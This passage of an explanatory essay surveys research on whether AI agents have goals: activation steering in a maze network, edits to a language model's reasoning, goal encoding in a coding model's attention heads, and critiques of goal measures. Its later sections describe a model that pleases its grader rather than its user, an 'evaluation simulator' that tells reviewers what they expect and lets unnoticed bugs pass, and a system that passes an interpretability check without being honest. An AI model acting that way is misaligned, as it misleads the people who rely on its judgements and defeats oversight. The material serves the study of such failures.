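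Setting just one of the network's 32,768 activations to a high value often made it head for the matching part of the maze. This didn't work everywhere, and moving the real cheese was more effective, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Still, the experiment shows that the network's internal representation of the cheese's location helps steer it, which is better evidence of a cheese-seeking goal than a decoder alone gives.

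The same approach mostly failed with GPT-OSS-20B. Arghal and colleagues replaced the activations in a single layer with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different position, and the model's move never changed in 456 attempts. Replacing the activations in every layer did change the move, but that is close to showing the model the other grid.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same model in a grid with a key and a locked door. They tried to make it switch to a specific different move, either by editing its activations near the end of its reasoning or by adding to its reasoning a sentence that said another move was correct.

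| What the researchers changed | How often the model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Activations, in a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Activations, in a random direction | 3.6% |
| All activations in one layer for the last 12 tokens (pieces of text) | 20.8% |
| Added a sentence when the model was at least 95% sure of its eventual move | 62.5% |
| Added a sentence when it was less than 70% sure | 100% |

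A decoder could use these activations to predict how decided the model was, but the targeted edit worked no better than a random one. Okcu and colleagues point out that different edits might have succeeded. Until one does, the decoder's success is little evidence of what controls the model's choice.

The clearest success with a language model so far comes from Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a coding model lists of two to four tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. Just before the model began a task, they recorded the output of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. When they inserted this record into a separate run and asked what the code was doing, the model described the coming task correctly about 90% of the time. When they inserted it into a run on a program in another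 language, the model carried out the same task in up to 96% of cases.

In a further test, the researchers changed the information that a larger set of 250 heads took from the task list, so that it indicated a different next task. The model switched to that task about 94% of the time. An aim that stays the same when the programming language changes seems more like a goal than a habit of writing certain words would.

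But these were steps in an assigned task, and the method doesn't reveal why the model was carrying it out. A model whose objective is to please its grader could represent "check for palindromes" the same way as one whose objective is to help its user. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find the model's representations of what the grader wants and what the user wants, alter each one, and see which change affects the code.

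Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that the model doesn't seem to hold on to its aim as it writes. It keeps rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has already done. Some philosophers think an intention has to persist until the agent fulfils it, and on that view the model's representation doesn't count as a goal. It does count if a goal only has to be explicitly represented whenever it causes behaviour.

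### Is there a fact about what the agent wants?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either an agent's behavior or its internals can settle what its goal is. They argue that measures of goal-directedness capture how well a researcher's chosen model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard first criticise the idea that an agent has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal predicts its behaviour. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so an observer can't distinguish random wandering from perfect pursuit. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that one existing measure handles this by scoring any goal the agent can't affect as zero. That seems right, because an observer who gets a zero knows to try another maze.

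Deciding how finely to describe the goal is a harder problem. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another food, but there will always be more descriptions to test. The best reply is to say only which of several listed goals fits the mouse's choices, and to add to the list when a difference starts to matter. Even this is difficult with a second mouse, since each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This seriously limits what an observer can work out in practice, but it doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

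Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection to internal measures is that different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

This is weak evidence that there was nothing to find. A network's weights determine everything it does, and running each network on examples of both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned. Mini and colleagues studied a single network's activations and checked their interpretation by changing those activations, so they didn't need a method that works on every network. The objection does show that a decoder built for one network may be useless on another.

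They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. An experimenter can test for this with a yellow ball. If the mouse chases the ball too, "something yellow" is the better description of its goal.

Several descriptions might still predict the mouse equally well in every test anyone can devise, and then which one we call its goal may be a matter of convention. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goal measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, but that still can't distinguish between goals that differ only outside the simulation.

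### When training can't tell two goals apart

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that rewarding correct answers can't guarantee an honest system. So a developer can't be sure of avoiding these difficulties by training a system this way to report what it believes and then asking it.

Suppose developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, and reward it for agreeing with a human reviewer. An honest system reports its own judgement. An *evaluation simulator* instead predicts what the reviewer will say. If the reviewer makes no mistakes during training, both systems earn the full reward. They give different answers only when a program contains a bug that they can detect but the reviewer misses.

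The theorem applies to any training method that doesn't favor one system over another when both perform perfectly in training. Such a method may produce the simulator, however much correct feedback it uses. If the reviewer makes predictable mistakes, the simulator scores higher than the honest system, so every system that performs perfectly is a simulator.

The proof shows only that training may produce the wrong system. Real training methods break ties between solutions because some are easier to learn than others. If reporting one's own judgement is easier to learn than modelling a reviewer, training may favour honesty. But the same tie-breaker may not favour honesty in another system.

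The theorem is also limited to feedback that depends on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could use evidence from inside the system as feedback too. This would distinguish the two systems if they represent different things, but training might then produce a system that passes the decoder's check without becoming honest. Using the decoder only for testing would avoid that.

The decoder can run into the same ambiguity as the system. If researchers train it on code that the reviewer judged correctly, it could learn to read either "this code is correct" or "the reviewer will think this code is correct". Researchers could test which it learned by planting bugs known to fool reviewers and checking the decoder's answer. They could then alter the representation the decoder reads and check whether the system's verdict changes as predicted. This works only for known bugs, so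 researchers would have to assume that the result carries over to undiscovered ones.
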